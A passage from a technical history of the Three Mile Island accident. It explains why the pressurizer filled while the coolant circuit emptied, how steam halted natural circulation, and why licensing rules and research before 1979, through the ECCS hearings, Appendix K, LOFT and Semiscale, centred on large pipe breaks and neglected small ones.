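Without feedwater, the steam generators boil dry, and the high-pressure injection water has to absorb the heat as it flows through the core and out of the valve. At full flow, there is enough water to do this. If operators throttle the pumps, heat removal and the water supply both fail. At Three Mile Island, the plant lost feedwater and operators throttled the pumps. Restoring feedwater did not replace the water that had escaped through the valve.

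When the Semiscale team recreated the accident, the pressure stayed between 6 and 7 MPa for the rest of the test after the water began to boil. That is well above the pressure of the core flood tanks and well below the pressure at which high-pressure injection (HPI) should start.

A hole in a cold leg causes a different problem, because HPI water enters there and some of it can run straight out. According to *Analysis of Small Breaks in the Reactor Coolant Pump Discharge Piping* (1978), Babcock & Wilcox found in April 1978 that its earlier small-break analyses had not used the worst location, the pipe just downstream of a main pump. A break there required operators to act early in the accident.

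### Why the pressurizer fills while the circuit empties

Suppose a cold leg springs a leak while all the water in the circuit is still subcooled. The pressurizer's steam pushes water down into the circuit to make up the loss, so the level and the pressure fall together. Operators who read the level as a measure of the whole circuit will be right. With an open valve on top of the pressurizer the sequence is different:

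1. Steam leaves through the valve, and the pressure at the top of the tank falls. Water from the hot leg moves up into the tank through the surge line, the pipe that joins them.
2. The water in the pressurizer was already at its boiling point, so the drop in pressure makes it boil. The bubbles spread through it and take up room.
3. HPI starts and adds cold water to the circuit. Some of the added volume goes to the pressurizer, where the rising water replaces the steam that has left.
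4. The pressure drops to the boiling point of the water in the hot legs, and steam forms there and under the lid of the vessel. It needs about 14 times the room of the water it came from, so it drives more water up the surge line.
5. Steam and water keep moving up towards the open valve and hold up the water in the tank. In Babcock & Wilcox plants the surge line also dips before it rises, like the trap under a sink, so the water in the pressurizer does not simply drain back when the hot leg empties.

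A small amount of steam elsewhere in the reactor coolant system can push enough water into the pressurizer to nearly fill it. Boiling one tonne of water at 9.3 MPa increases its volume by 18 cubic metres, nearly as much as the whole steam space in a pressurizer of this type in normal operation. The level reading was therefore correct for the pressurizer but misleading as a guide to how much water remained in the rest of the system.

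The same arithmetic shows how a circuit can lose a third of its water without the pressurizer level revealing the loss. The reactor at Three Mile Island lost 32,000 gallons, or about 120 cubic metres, in the first 100 minutes. Filling that space with steam at 7 MPa takes only 4.4 tonnes, which the decay heat can produce in three or four minutes.

Once the rising water reached the valve, the valve began to pass water or a steam-water mixture instead of steam, so the circuit lost more mass and each kilogram carried away less heat.

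### How steam stops natural circulation

With the main pumps off, a circuit full of water can still move heat from the core to the steam generators. The water in the hot leg is lighter than the water in the cold leg, so it rises, cools in the steam generator, becomes heavier and sinks back. Engineers call this natural circulation. Its driving force is small because water at 307°C is only about 5 percent lighter than water at 285°C. The difference in weight between ten-metre columns at these temperatures equals the weight of about half a metre of water.

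Half a metre of driving force is enough to keep water circulating when the circuit is full, because the water descending on one side balances the water climbing on the other. In a Babcock & Wilcox plant, steam gathers in the high bend at the top of the hot leg and breaks the column of water. To keep flowing, the water has to climb to the top of the bend and spill over, but that force will not lift it past a deep pocket of steam, so the flow stops. The steam generator may then take almost no heat from the core, even when it is full of cold feedwater outside its tubes.

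Steam can also carry heat to the steam generators, so the interruption need not be permanent. Loomis describes natural circulation passing through three stages as a circuit loses water. At first only water circulates, then a mixture of steam and water. Finally, steam rises from the core, condenses in the steam generator tubes and runs back to the vessel as water, a process called reflux condensation. In Semiscale, each stage could remove the core's decay heat.

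Semiscale had U-shaped tubes, in which steam can condense on the way up and the water can run back down. In a Babcock & Wilcox plant, steam has to pass over the bend and reach a part of the tubes that feedwater is cooling from outside, and the water inside the tubes has to be low enough to expose that part. After the water stops flowing and before enough tube is exposed, neither circulation nor condensation works well. Heat stays in the circuit and the pressure rises, which increases the leak and reduces the HPI flow. As the circuit drains further, condensation may start and bring the pressure down again. If HPI refills the circuit instead, the steam pocket has to condense or shrink before water can flow over the bend.

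Hydrogen makes this worse because it does not condense. By mid-morning on 28 March the hot legs at Three Mile Island held hydrogen as well as steam, and feeding water to the steam generators could not restart the flow. The crew restored the flow only that evening, when they restarted a main pump.

### How much water the core needed

The HPI flow before and after the crew cut it can be compared with the heat it had to absorb. Three Mile Island Unit 2 had a rated power of 2,772 MW and was running at 97 percent of it. Taking decay heat an hour after shutdown as 1.2 percent of the power before it:

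0.012 × 0.97 × 2,772 MW ≈ 32 MW

Water from the storage tank enters at around 20°C. At 7 MPa, it takes up about 1.2 MJ per kilogram before it starts to boil and a further 1.5 MJ as it turns to steam. If all the injected water boils away, the flow needed is

32 MW ÷ 2.7 MJ/kg ≈ 12 kg a second, or about 190 gallons a minute

If the water only warms to the boiling point and leaves as liquid, the required flow is about 27 kg a second, or 430 gallons a minute.

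The two HPI pumps supplied 1,000 gallons a minute, or 63 kg a second. That much water could absorb the whole 32 MW by warming from 20°C to about 140°C, without boiling. After the crew throttled HPI, the supply was at most 100 gallons a minute, or 6.3 kg a second. Even if all of this water turned to steam, it would absorb only 17 MW, about half the heat. The other 15 MW would boil water already in the circuit, at about 37 tonnes an hour.

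The estimate leaves out several things that added or removed heat. From the eighth minute on, the steam generators were removing heat, so while the main pumps ran, the injected water did not have to absorb all of it. That is the main reason the core survived its first 100 minutes on so little water. But the pumps also added several megawatts of heat each by churning the water, and the hot steel of the vessel and pipes gave up heat as the pressure fell.

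The largest omission is the leak. Water that leaves through the valve as liquid removes no heat by boiling, and the throttled pumps could not have kept up with the leak even if the core had produced no heat. At full flow they could have supplied both the 320 gallons a minute needed to replace the average loss and the 430 needed to absorb the heat without boiling, though a fuller circuit would also have leaked faster.

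Decay heat also falls with time. When Frederick cut the flow, four and a half minutes into the accident, it was about twice what it would be an hour later. Absorbing it without boiling would have taken nearly all of the 1,000 gallons a minute he was cutting.

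## Why did rules and research centre on the largest break?

Before a reactor is allowed to run, its owner must show by calculation that it would withstand a set of design-basis accidents. By the early 1970s the most important of these was the double-ended break, in which the largest pipe in the cooling circuit snaps and water pours from both ends. No other pipe break empties the circuit faster or releases as much steam into the containment building at once.

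The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Through most of the 1960s, the AEC relied on the containment building as the last independent barrier, expecting it to hold the radioactivity even if the emergency core cooling system (ECCS) failed and the core melted. According to *ECCS Integrity Questioned*, an online history of the dispute, a task force reported in 1967 that a melting core could breach the building in some severe accidents. From then on, regulators had to be confident that the ECCS would keep the core from melting, but they had very little experimental evidence about it.

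LOFT was supposed to supply that evidence. Its planners conceived it in 1963 to study the rupture of a main pipe, but weak management, redesigns and the AEC's diversion of money to breeder reactors delayed it for years. Semiscale, the small electrically heated rig, was running long before LOFT.

### The water that missed the core

Between November 1970 and March 1971, the Semiscale team heated a simulated core nine inches (23 cm) across, let the water escape through a simulated break and injected emergency water. Steam in the vessel held the injected water back, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core, an effect engineers call bypass. *Proving the Principle*, the Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site, makes the stronger claim that steam keeps out all of the emergency water after certain accidents.

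The rig was a poor model of a power station, so the tests did not show that a real plant's emergency cooling would fail. But the injected water did not reach the core in the tests, and every safety calculation for a large break depended on it doing so.

The AEC responded on 29 June 1971 with interim acceptance criteria that a plant's calculated emergency cooling had to meet. The main one limited cladding temperature to 2,300°F (1,260°C). The criteria applied at once, without the usual period for public comment. A court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975) quotes the AEC as saying it wanted to put into effect standards based on new information, including the Semiscale results. Some utilities would have to run their reactors at lower power to stay within the limits.

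The interim criteria satisfied few people outside the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, attacked them as inadequate, and some critics wanted all eleven operating plants shut down. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had some of the same doubts but did not share the critics' alarm. One of the AEC's licensing boards announced that it did not know enough to approve new licences. In November 1971 the AEC ordered public hearings on whether to keep the criteria or change them.

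### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The hearings began in early 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half, producing a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. The participants included the four reactor manufacturers, a group of 17 utilities, three states and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of about 60 organisations and individuals opposed to the AEC's position. By April 1973 the coalition had spent more than 50 of the first 122 days questioning other parties' witnesses. Proposals ranged from a temperature limit of 2,700°F (1,480°C) to a near halt in licensing. In 1973 critics also argued in the suit *Nader v. Ray* that plants licensed under the interim criteria were unsafe and that a court should stop them (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973).

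Both sides were arguing about whether the emergency core cooling system (ECCS) would work after a pipe broke. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the hearing board had barred the parties from exploring what might cause a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), how likely one was, or what would follow if the core melted. The AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) defends these rulings at length. The staff wrote that the proceeding concerned "a large pipe rupture", and that other regulations dealt with breaks in the pressure vessel and in steam generator tubes. Their draft rule assumed that a LOCA had happened and that "certain ECCS equipment functions according to its design".

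The staff had practical reasons for these limits, since the hearings were already very long and a rule on cooling performance does not depend on why the pipe broke. The coalition objected, calling the rulings "prejudicial misconduct". With the limits in place, the most thorough public examination of emergency cooling ever held in the United States did not require anyone to rank accidents by how often they were likely to happen.

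### The 1974 rule

The AEC published the final rule in January 1974. Its limits are still in force, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* gives them as follows:

- The cladding may not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C).
- Oxidation may not consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The reaction between cladding and steam may not produce more than 1 percent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
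- The core must keep a shape that water can cool.
- Cooling must continue for as long as the fuel's radioactivity requires.

The reaction at Three Mile Island exceeded the hydrogen limit by an estimated factor of forty or more.

A plant's owner shows compliance by calculation, and Appendix K to the rule sets out the assumptions. Many are deliberately pessimistic. Under the text now in force, *ECCS Evaluation Models* in the Code of Federal Regulations, analysts normally assume the reactor was running at 1.02 times its licensed power and multiply the standard values for decay heat by 1.2, which together add about 22 percent to the decay heat. To account for the Semiscale result, they must subtract all the emergency water injected during the bypass period after a cold-leg break, as if none of it had reached the core. They must also assume the most damaging single failure in the emergency cooling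 equipment, such as a pump that does not start.

Nobody could calculate a large break accurately, and the hearings could not solve that problem, so the AEC required a calculation that assumed the more dangerous outcome at each uncertain step. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988) amended the rule in light of later research, and plants may now use realistic calculations if they account for the uncertainty.

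### Why the focus made sense

In 1971 the AEC had good reasons to put the large break first. The Semiscale tests had raised doubt about whether emergency cooling water would reach the core, and no computer code or experiment could settle the question. The large break also determined the size of the biggest emergency equipment, the core flood tanks and the low-pressure pumps, so a mistake would have been built into every plant. If the design is wrong, a large break overheats the core within minutes, leaving no time to correct anything, whereas in a slower accident someone may be able to intervene.

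Public pressure also favoured research on large breaks. The critics had found a real weakness and pressed the point in the hearings, the courts and the newspapers, and the AEC could answer them only with better evidence on large breaks. During the hearings Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's new chairman, moved safety research to a new division and secured much more money for it, especially for work on emergency cooling.

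The priority lasted after the hearings ended. In *Light Water Reactor Safety Research in the United States*, an overview written at the NRC in about 1977, Bennett, Tong and Murley write that the LOCA was one of some 47 kinds of initiating event analysed in plant safety reports, but received most of the research attention, largely because of the hearings and the severity of such an accident. They do not mention frequency as a reason.

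### The bounding argument

Studying the large break closely did not require anyone to neglect the small one. That took a further step in the reasoning. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that regulators and industry had asked what the worst possible equipment failure was, studied it diligently, and come to believe that if they could control it they need not worry about "less important" accidents. Written out as an argument, this belief has two premises and a conclusion:

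1. The largest break makes the greatest demand on the plant's emergency cooling.
2. The emergency cooling can meet that demand, even with pessimistic assumptions and one failed component.
3. Therefore it can also meet the demand of any smaller break.

Engineers routinely reason that a system able to handle the largest load can handle smaller ones, and they are often right. A bridge that carries a 40-tonne lorry will carry a car, because the car puts less of the same kind of load on it. But a reactor's emergency cooling has to meet several demands at once, and the reasoning holds only for those that grow with the size of the break.

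Larger breaks need a greater flow of water at low pressure. Flood tanks and low-pressure pumps that can refill the vessel after a double-ended break therefore have more than enough capacity for a small one, provided that the pressure falls far enough for them to work. The 1974 rule was a strong test of these components and of how quickly they start.

The large-break calculation was a weak test of a plant's high pressure injection (HPI). Even at full flow, the two HPI pumps at Three Mile Island would have needed about an hour and a half to fill the circuit from empty, so such pumps contribute very little in the first minutes of a large break. In a small break, the core may depend on them.

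The steam generators and their feedwater also hardly matter after a large break but are essential when the hole is as small as the relief valve. A smaller hole thus makes the plant depend on more equipment, and for longer.

The argument also does not cover equipment that fails in combination. According to the President's Commission, applicants for a licence had to analyse only single failures, not two components failing independently. At Three Mile Island the auxiliary feedwater was blocked and the pilot-operated relief valve (PORV) stuck open within the same 15 seconds. The NRC's review concentrated on items labelled "safety-related". The PORV and the block valve behind it could each have stopped the leak, but neither had that label because the other was there.

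The largest omission was the operators. Analysts believed that leaving them out of the calculation made the result more pessimistic, since a real crew could only help. Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, told the commission that the operator was seen as "a force for good" and that discounting him was "a measure of conservatism". This was a fair assumption for an accident that is over before the crew can act. In a small break, however, the crew has hours to help or do harm, and a calculation without them ignores the possibility that they will turn the pumps off.

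That omission also affected the control room. The commission reports that as early as 1975 the NRC considered requiring extra instruments for diagnosing accidents. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, opposed them, partly because it believed they would cover accidents beyond the design basis, and the NRC delayed the requirement. The industry's objection would have been reasonable if the design-basis accidents had covered everything worse than routine trouble.

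This argument leaves out frequency. Frequency would not matter if a plant could handle every break, but it matters a great deal once some small breaks turn out not to be covered, because small failures happen far more often than the rupture of a main pipe. For this reason, the commission thought that combinations of minor faults deserved thorough study. The AEC had by then begun to estimate accident frequencies in a study known as WASH-1400, but these estimates played no part in the licensing rules. Opinion on the large break later shifted. Pietrangelo (2002) petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on the industry's behalf to allow an alternative to the double-ended break in ECCS calculations, and at a meeting in 2004 NRC staff described such breaks as very unlikely.

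### Where the analysts stopped

On paper, the 1974 rule covers more than the largest break. It requires analysts to calculate enough loss-of-coolant accidents of different sizes and locations to be sure they have included the most severe. Appendix K calls for a spectrum of pipe breaks, up to the double-ended rupture of the largest pipe.

The spectrum of break sizes was meant to find the worst case, judged by how hot and how oxidised the cladding became. Analysts therefore worked down through the sizes until their calculations showed the core staying covered with water. Covered fuel does not overheat, and a smaller hole loses water more slowly, so they assumed that anything smaller would be milder and stopped there, at about 0.04 square feet for cold-leg breaks.

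This stopping rule is safe only if a smaller break always leaks less water and the pumps replace it just as well, and neither is guaranteed. In Semiscale tests, and in the RELAP4 calculation for Babcock & Wilcox plants, the smaller of two breaks could leave the core with less water.

Calculation methods for small breaks were also less developed. In April 1973 the AEC staff noted that, for certain classes of reactor, they had not yet accepted any method for breaks under 0.5 square feet and would judge such methods case by case. A hole of that size is about 25 cm across and has 68 times the area of the PORV's opening.

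A stuck valve fitted the rule badly in any case, because the rule defines a LOCA by "breaks in pipes". Even a calculation for a hole of the PORV's size might not have revealed a problem. With HPI running as designed, the core would probably have stayed covered, and the plant would have met every limit. No limit covered what the operators would see on the pressurizer gauge during such a leak.

### The physicists' review of 1975

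Before Three Mile Island, one prominent group, a panel set up by the American Physical Society, did question the reliance on a few chosen accidents. Harold Lewis of the University of California, Santa Barbara, led its dozen physicists, chemists and engineers. The AEC and the National Science Foundation paid for the panel's year of work, and it reported in April 1975. Physics Today's *Nuclear reactor safety* reprints the report's summary.

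The panel found no reason for "substantial short-range concern" about reactor safety, but it had reservations about the "almost exclusive emphasis" in licensing on design-basis accidents, which it described as highly stylized. It worried that other kinds of accident would get too little attention in the design, licensing and operation of plants. It also thought that analysts had neglected transients, the disturbances in pressure, temperature or power that a plant can expect from time to time. The accident at Three Mile Island started as a transient, a loss of feedwater.

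The panel also said that operators appeared to start or worsen at least a few potentially significant incidents every year, and that without diligence, human error and poor quality control could become the limiting factors in safety. It recommended better-designed controls, more automation and more simulator training, especially for accidents. Such training would have helped only on a simulator that could reproduce the accident in question, and the Three Mile Island crew did not have one.

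The panel also wanted more realistic calculations and experiments, instead of ones that "merely attempt to set upper limits" on how a reactor behaves. This criticism applies to the bounding argument, because an operator cannot work out from an upper limit on cladding temperature how the accident will look from the control room. For LOFT, the panel advised a flexible programme with some tests starting from abnormal plant conditions, because the designers tended to start every simulated accident from normal ones.

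The summary does not mention small breaks, so it would be too generous to call this a warning about them. Most of the panel's detailed advice on research concerned whether scaled tests and codes could show that emergency cooling would work at full size, the question from the hearings. The panel doubted that they could and recommended planning for larger integral tests, alternative cooling systems and better containment. If the government had followed all of this advice, much of the money would still have gone to large breaks.

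The NRC did take up part of the panel's concern. By about 1977, according to Bennett and colleagues, research on reactor operation, including human engineering, was one of five elements in the NRC's safety programme. They called this research relatively new and said it was getting more and more attention.

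## What had been tested and analysed for small breaks by March 1979?

The NRC's revised plan for reactor safety research, issued in February 1979 (NUREG-0006, Revision 1), did not schedule a small-break test in the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a working reactor in Idaho, until 1981. Semiscale, an electrically heated rig, had run one small-break test in 1975 and another in January 1979. Reactor vendors had analysed many small breaks, but rarely one as small as the opening of a stuck-open relief valve.

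### LOFT's schedule

| Date | LOFT tests | Break |
|---|---|---|
| Finished by mid-1978 | Series L1: five tests without nuclear heat | Main pipe, at full or half size |
| 9 December 1978 | L2-2: the first test with nuclear heat | Double-ended |
| 1979 onwards | The rest of series L2 | Double-ended |
| 1981 | Small and intermediate breaks | Smaller than the main pipe |
| 1985 | Transients without shutdown | None: the control rods fail to drop during a disturbance |

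The L2 tests all used the same break so that the experimenters could see what changed as they raised the core's power. *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) lists six tests. The first four differed only in power, and the last two examined a loss of outside electricity and fuel rods filled with pressurised gas. The team dropped the first test, which was at low power, because it expected to learn little from it. According to EG&G Idaho's *Quarterly Technical Progress Report on Water Reactor Safety Programs* (1978), the main aim was to test a double-ended break at full power as early in the series as possible.

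None of the tests run before the accident could show much about a small break. The pressure after a small break depends on how decay heat balances the heat that escapes, but in the L1 tests the core gave off no heat. The whole circuit was also at one temperature, so nothing could drive natural circulation. L2-2 had nuclear heat, but it lasted only about a minute and the main pumps ran throughout. The high pressure injection (HPI) pumps started after 12 seconds, the core flood tank after 18 and the low-pressure pumps after 29, and water had refilled the core by 55 seconds.

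In L2-2, the hottest cladding reached 516°C within six seconds, and by about eight seconds water had cooled it back to the coolant's boiling point. The RELAP4 code had predicted the rise but not the early cooling, which surprised the modellers.

Leach and Linebarger traced the error to RELAP4's calculation of the flow out of the break. After about four seconds, hotter fluid from the core reached the broken cold leg and boiled there, which greatly reduced the flow out of the break. The intact loop was still delivering water to the vessel, and the surplus went down the side of the vessel and up through the core. RELAP4 uses one formula for water leaving a break and another for a boiling mixture, and it had switched between them too late. The analysts scaled down the calculated flow and lowered the steam content at which the code switched from 2 percent to 0.25 percent. The code then reproduced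 the cooling in L2-2, but with the same adjustment it failed to predict the cooling in the next test, L2-3, in May 1979.

Leach and Linebarger thought that the same early cooling would probably occur in a full-size plant after a large break, which would mean that licensing calculations overstated the danger by more than anyone had thought. But the code had miscalculated the flow through the break, and a small-break calculation has to get that flow right for hours.

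### Semiscale's small breaks

From August 1974 the Semiscale team ran 60 tests in Mod-1, the version of the rig before Mod-3. The tests included one documented small break, S-02-6 of November 1975, in which the area of the hole was 6 percent of a cold leg's cross-section.

A 6 percent break is small compared with a severed pipe but large compared with a stuck valve. In a full-size plant, it is a hole of 0.25 square feet, about 17 cm across. The pilot-operated relief valve (PORV) at Three Mile Island had an opening one thirty-fourth as large, less than 0.2 percent of the pipe's cross-section. At 9.3 MPa, steam leaving through the 6 percent hole could remove more than 400 MW, about seven times the decay heat ten minutes after shutdown. With a hole of that size, the pressure falls unaided until the flood tanks and low-pressure pumps can work, so the test could not show the pressure stalling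 or rising again.

Mod-1 was also a poor model of a slow accident. Its broken loop had passive substitutes for the working components in the intact loop, so the rig could not show how a steam generator on that side would remove heat. Testing much smaller holes was difficult in practice too. Scaled down by volume, the PORV would have been a hole about 0.7 mm across in Semiscale and nearly 4 mm across in LOFT. Semiscale could lose as much heat through its pipe walls as its simulated core produced.

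The reactor vendors predicted S-02-6 poorly with their own codes. Faulty measurements made the comparison harder to interpret, since a mismatch could come from either the codes or the data. The Semiscale team repeated the test as S-07-10B in the new Mod-3 rig on 19 January 1979. The repeat took place more than three years after the original and 68 days before the accident, which left little time to correct a code and even less to change operator training.

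*Analysis of a Simulated Small Break in the Semiscale System* (Cartmill, 1979) examined a small-break test in Mod-1, probably S-02-6. Some engineers had worried that a small break might be more harmful than a large one because it lasts longer. Cartmill found it less harmful within the scope of the testing. That is believable for a 6 percent break, but it is weak evidence that smaller breaks are milder still, because a break that large puts little strain on high-pressure injection, feedwater or the operators.

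The large break got far more attention. Two of the Mod-1 tests, S-06-3 and S-06-6, used double-ended breaks to imitate a planned LOFT test. The NRC made S-06-3 a standard problem, a test for code users to calculate so that they could compare results. When Mod-3 started up in June 1978, its first two tests supplied data on how water refills a hot core.

Little of EG&G Idaho's other research for the NRC dealt with small breaks. The company's summary for April to June 1978 covers six programmes and mentions no small-break test. One of the six tested fuel rods, singly and in clusters, under several kinds of accident, including sudden surges of power and a loss of flow past the rods. The NRC was therefore studying more than pipe breaks, but these tests examined the fuel rather than the behaviour of a whole cooling circuit.

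The foreign collaboration that EG&G Idaho described had the same emphasis. In the 3-D project, American engineers designed instruments for German and Japanese experiments on refilling the core after a large break. Milton Plesset chaired the emergency cooling subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). At a meeting twelve weeks after the accident, he put the American share of this international programme at $59 million, although the United States was building none of the new facilities (NRC, *Subcommittee Meeting on Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, 1979). He said that emergency cooling took the largest part of the safety research budget and that people always asked whether its share was disproportionate. He thought that perhaps it had been in some respects and not in others.

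### What the vendors had calculated

Calculations covered more than experiments did. On 8 January 1976 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted Babcock & Wilcox's reports on small breaks in the company's three sizes of plant, with 145, 177 and 205 fuel assemblies. Three Mile Island Unit 2 was a 177-assembly plant.

Babcock & Wilcox used three programs in turn. CRAFT divided the cooling circuit into volumes and calculated the pressure and the amount of water left. If the core became uncovered, FOAM calculated the height of the boiling mixture around the rods, and THETA then calculated the temperature of the hottest rod. CRAFT used about 30 volumes for a large break and about 15 for a small one. The coarser division presumably saved computer time, since a slow accident takes many more time steps. But the course of a small break depends heavily on where steam collects, and a model with fewer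 volumes locates the steam less precisely.

On 14 April 1978, Babcock & Wilcox reported that it had misidentified the worst break location, more than two years after the NRC had accepted its small-break reports. *Analysis of Small Breaks in the Reactor Coolant Pump Discharge Piping*, dated ten days later, gave new results for the class of plant that included Three Mile Island Unit 2.

In October 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened an investigation into whether Babcock & Wilcox had properly analysed another case, a small break with the main pumps running. Running pumps can send more water out through the hole, leaving too little to cover the core if they stop, as happened at Three Mile Island.

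After the accident, the NRC staff reviewed the company's small-break work, and Rosztoczy of the NRC staff presented the review at the June 1979 meeting. He said that most of the analysis had covered breaks that depressurised the circuit completely, so that each part of the emergency cooling came on in turn. There was limited information on smaller breaks, for which the pressure can stall or rise again, but the operating plants' safety analysis reports did not include it.

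At the same meeting Catton, a professor who advised the subcommittee, called the method for calculating heat removal by the steam generators "extremely crude". The analysts took the heat flow through the tubes at the start of the accident and multiplied it by a factor that changed with time. The actual heat flow depends on what is inside the tubes and on how much feedwater surrounds them, and both change as a small break develops. This approximation matters much less in a large-break calculation.

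Catton also asked why steam should fill the top of the reactor vessel before it gathered in the high bend of the hot leg. He pointed out that only 50 cubic feet (1.4 cubic metres) of steam would block the bend. At 9.3 MPa that is about 70 kg, which the decay heat an hour after shutdown could produce in three seconds if none of it condensed. Getting the amount of steam wrong by a few seconds' boiling, or wrongly guessing where it goes, could therefore change whether the calculation shows water circulating.

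The deliberately pessimistic assumptions in the licensing rules gave less protection for small breaks than for large ones. Rosztoczy told the subcommittee that the rules in Appendix K apply to breaks of every size, but that many of these assumptions might do little for small ones. The requirement to subtract emergency water that bypasses the core, for instance, is meant for a vessel that empties in seconds. The one exception he named was the requirement to multiply decay heat by 1.2, which he considered a substantial margin for small breaks too. This makes the calculated core boil away more water, but it does not correct errors in where the calculation places the steam.

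### Data that did not exist

Better codes would have needed better measurements than anyone had made, including measurements of natural circulation with steam and water together, especially in Babcock & Wilcox plants, which had tall hot legs.

The other gap was the flow of steam and water through relief valves. An opening the size of the PORV passes about 9 kg of steam a second at 9.3 MPa, and by a rough estimate two to three times as much if the fluid reaching it is water at its boiling point. An hour after shutdown, the core at Three Mile Island needed about 12 kg of water a second if all of it boiled away. A calculation of the leak that assumed the wrong fluid could therefore be wrong by as much water as the core needed. Even for the plain pipe opening in L2-2, RELAP4 had mistimed the change from water to boiling mixture. A relief valve has a narrower and more crooked passage, and in the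 accident the fluid reaching it changed more than once.

By contrast, the failure rate of these valves could be worked out from operating experience. Rosztoczy told the June meeting that in about 30 reactor-years at Babcock & Wilcox plants, the relief valves had opened 148 times and failed to close on three of those occasions, or about 2% of the time. An independent estimate, which he thought came from a reactor safety study, had also put the chance at 2%.

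The valves opened so often by design. In these plants the PORV was set to open at a lower pressure than the one that shut down the reactor, so that the plant could ride out a brief disturbance without stopping. The figures work out as:

148 openings ÷ 30 reactor-years ≈ 5 openings a year in each plant

5 openings a year × 1/50 ≈ 1 stuck valve per plant every ten years

A plant running for 40 years could expect about four stuck valves. Three failures are too few for a precise rate, but even if the true figure were a third of this, a plant could still expect about one. The block valve should make most such failures harmless, provided the crew knows to close it.

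### Operators in the tests and calculations

Licensing analysts generally left operator actions out of their calculations. Babcock & Wilcox's small-break analysis of April 1978 was an exception, because it relied on early action by the crew to meet the regulatory criteria. Such an analysis assumes that operators will recognise the accident, but the crew at Three Mile Island did not.

The experiments contained no decisions of this kind. For L2-2, the LOFT team set the injection flows in advance to represent the loss of all the water sent to the broken loop and the failure of one set of pumps. This is a severe equipment failure by licensing standards, but nobody in a control room has to diagnose it. The objectives that Leach and Linebarger list for L2-2 and L2-3 all concern the fuel, coolant behaviour, emergency cooling, or data for checking codes. The test team also had little practice with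 slow accidents. One purpose of its first small-break test after Three Mile Island was to train LOFT's own operators to perform such experiments.

The NRC's February 1979 plan did include a chapter on human engineering, the design of controls, displays and tasks to suit the people who use them. This research was a separate part of the programme from the Idaho tests, though in a small break the course of the accident and the crew's interpretation of it depend on each other.

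The simulator that the Three Mile Island crew trained on was good only for ordinary operations, partly because of missing data. Nobody could have reliably simulated the later hours of the accident, when steam and then hydrogen blocked the flow of coolant. The first ten minutes would have been easier to simulate, because showing trainees the pressurizer filling while the pressure fell required only a rough model of boiling in the hot legs. The crew at Davis-Besse had seen the pressurizer fill in this way in September 1977.

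### The search for unexpected events

The NRC intended its tests to do more than confirm calculations. One stated aim of the February 1979 plan was to uncover unexpected events, and L2-2 had just done so by showing an early cooling of the core that the code had missed. The order of the programme is also defensible from an experimenter's point of view, because changing one thing at a time makes a result easier to interpret, and a team running a nuclear core through a violent accident for the first time has reason to start at low power and work up.

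But an integral test can reveal unexpected events only in the kind of accident it reproduces. Under the February plan, LOFT tests before 1981 could reveal them only for large breaks. Unexpected events in a slow accident would have to appear in Semiscale tests or at a power station.

A small-break test could have come earlier in the plan without new equipment. LOFT ran one on 31 May 1979, nine weeks after the accident, with the same cooling circuit and core as L2-2. The core produced no heat in that test, so it was simpler than a full simulation of a small break, but it included a leak from the top of the pressurizer. The NRC could have ordered such a test at any time after the L1 series if it had thought the question urgent.

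## Who had warned about small breaks and stuck valves?

Between 1971 and early 1979, engineers in Europe, at an American utility, at Babcock & Wilcox and at the NRC noticed that a leak from the top of the pressurizer makes the water level there rise. Several of them wrote that this might mislead operators into stopping the emergency cooling. No instruction about this reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

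### The Reactor Safety Study

In October 1975 the NRC published WASH-1400, a three-year study of the risks of reactor accidents. WASH-1400 had to estimate the frequency of accidents that had never happened, so it used event trees. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and splits in two at each safety system that should respond, depending on whether the system works or fails. Multiplying the starting frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that sequence of events.

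The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, has separate trees for holes 2 to 6 inches (5 to 15 cm) across and holes half an inch to 2 inches (1.3 to 5 cm) across. The PORV at Three Mile Island, with an opening a little over an inch wide, belongs in the smaller class. The appendix adapts its method from the decision trees used in business, but uses the term "event tree" because largely automatic safety systems leave few decisions to make.

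WASH-1400 found that the smallest breaks were among the largest contributors to risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Special Inquiry Group, which the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led after the accident, cited its estimate that the most serious category of accident was 50 times as likely to start with a very small break as with a large one. The main reason is that a plant has far more small pipes than large ones, and stricter codes govern the large ones. The group noted that the NRC nevertheless kept emphasizing large breaks in both licensing and research.

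Harold Lewis, who had led the physicists' 1975 review, also led a review of WASH-1400 for the NRC. His group reported in September 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. But it pointed out that WASH-1400 had found transients, small breaks and human error to be important sources of risk, and that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect this. Five months later, the NRC's revised research plan still scheduled LOFT's first small-break test for 1981.

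WASH-1400 was only a partial warning about Babcock & Wilcox plants, because it studied a Westinghouse plant, Surry in Virginia. A loss of feedwater rarely opened the relief valve at Surry but nearly always opened it in Babcock & Wilcox plants, where a stuck valve was therefore a much more likely result.

### A rising level in Switzerland

In 1971 a Belgian, H. Dopchie, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission about the pressurizer level after a small leak from the steam space of a Westinghouse reactor. Westinghouse had analysed such a leak that year and found that the level would rise and keep high pressure injection (HPI) from starting automatically, because HPI in its older plants started only when both the pressure and the level were low.

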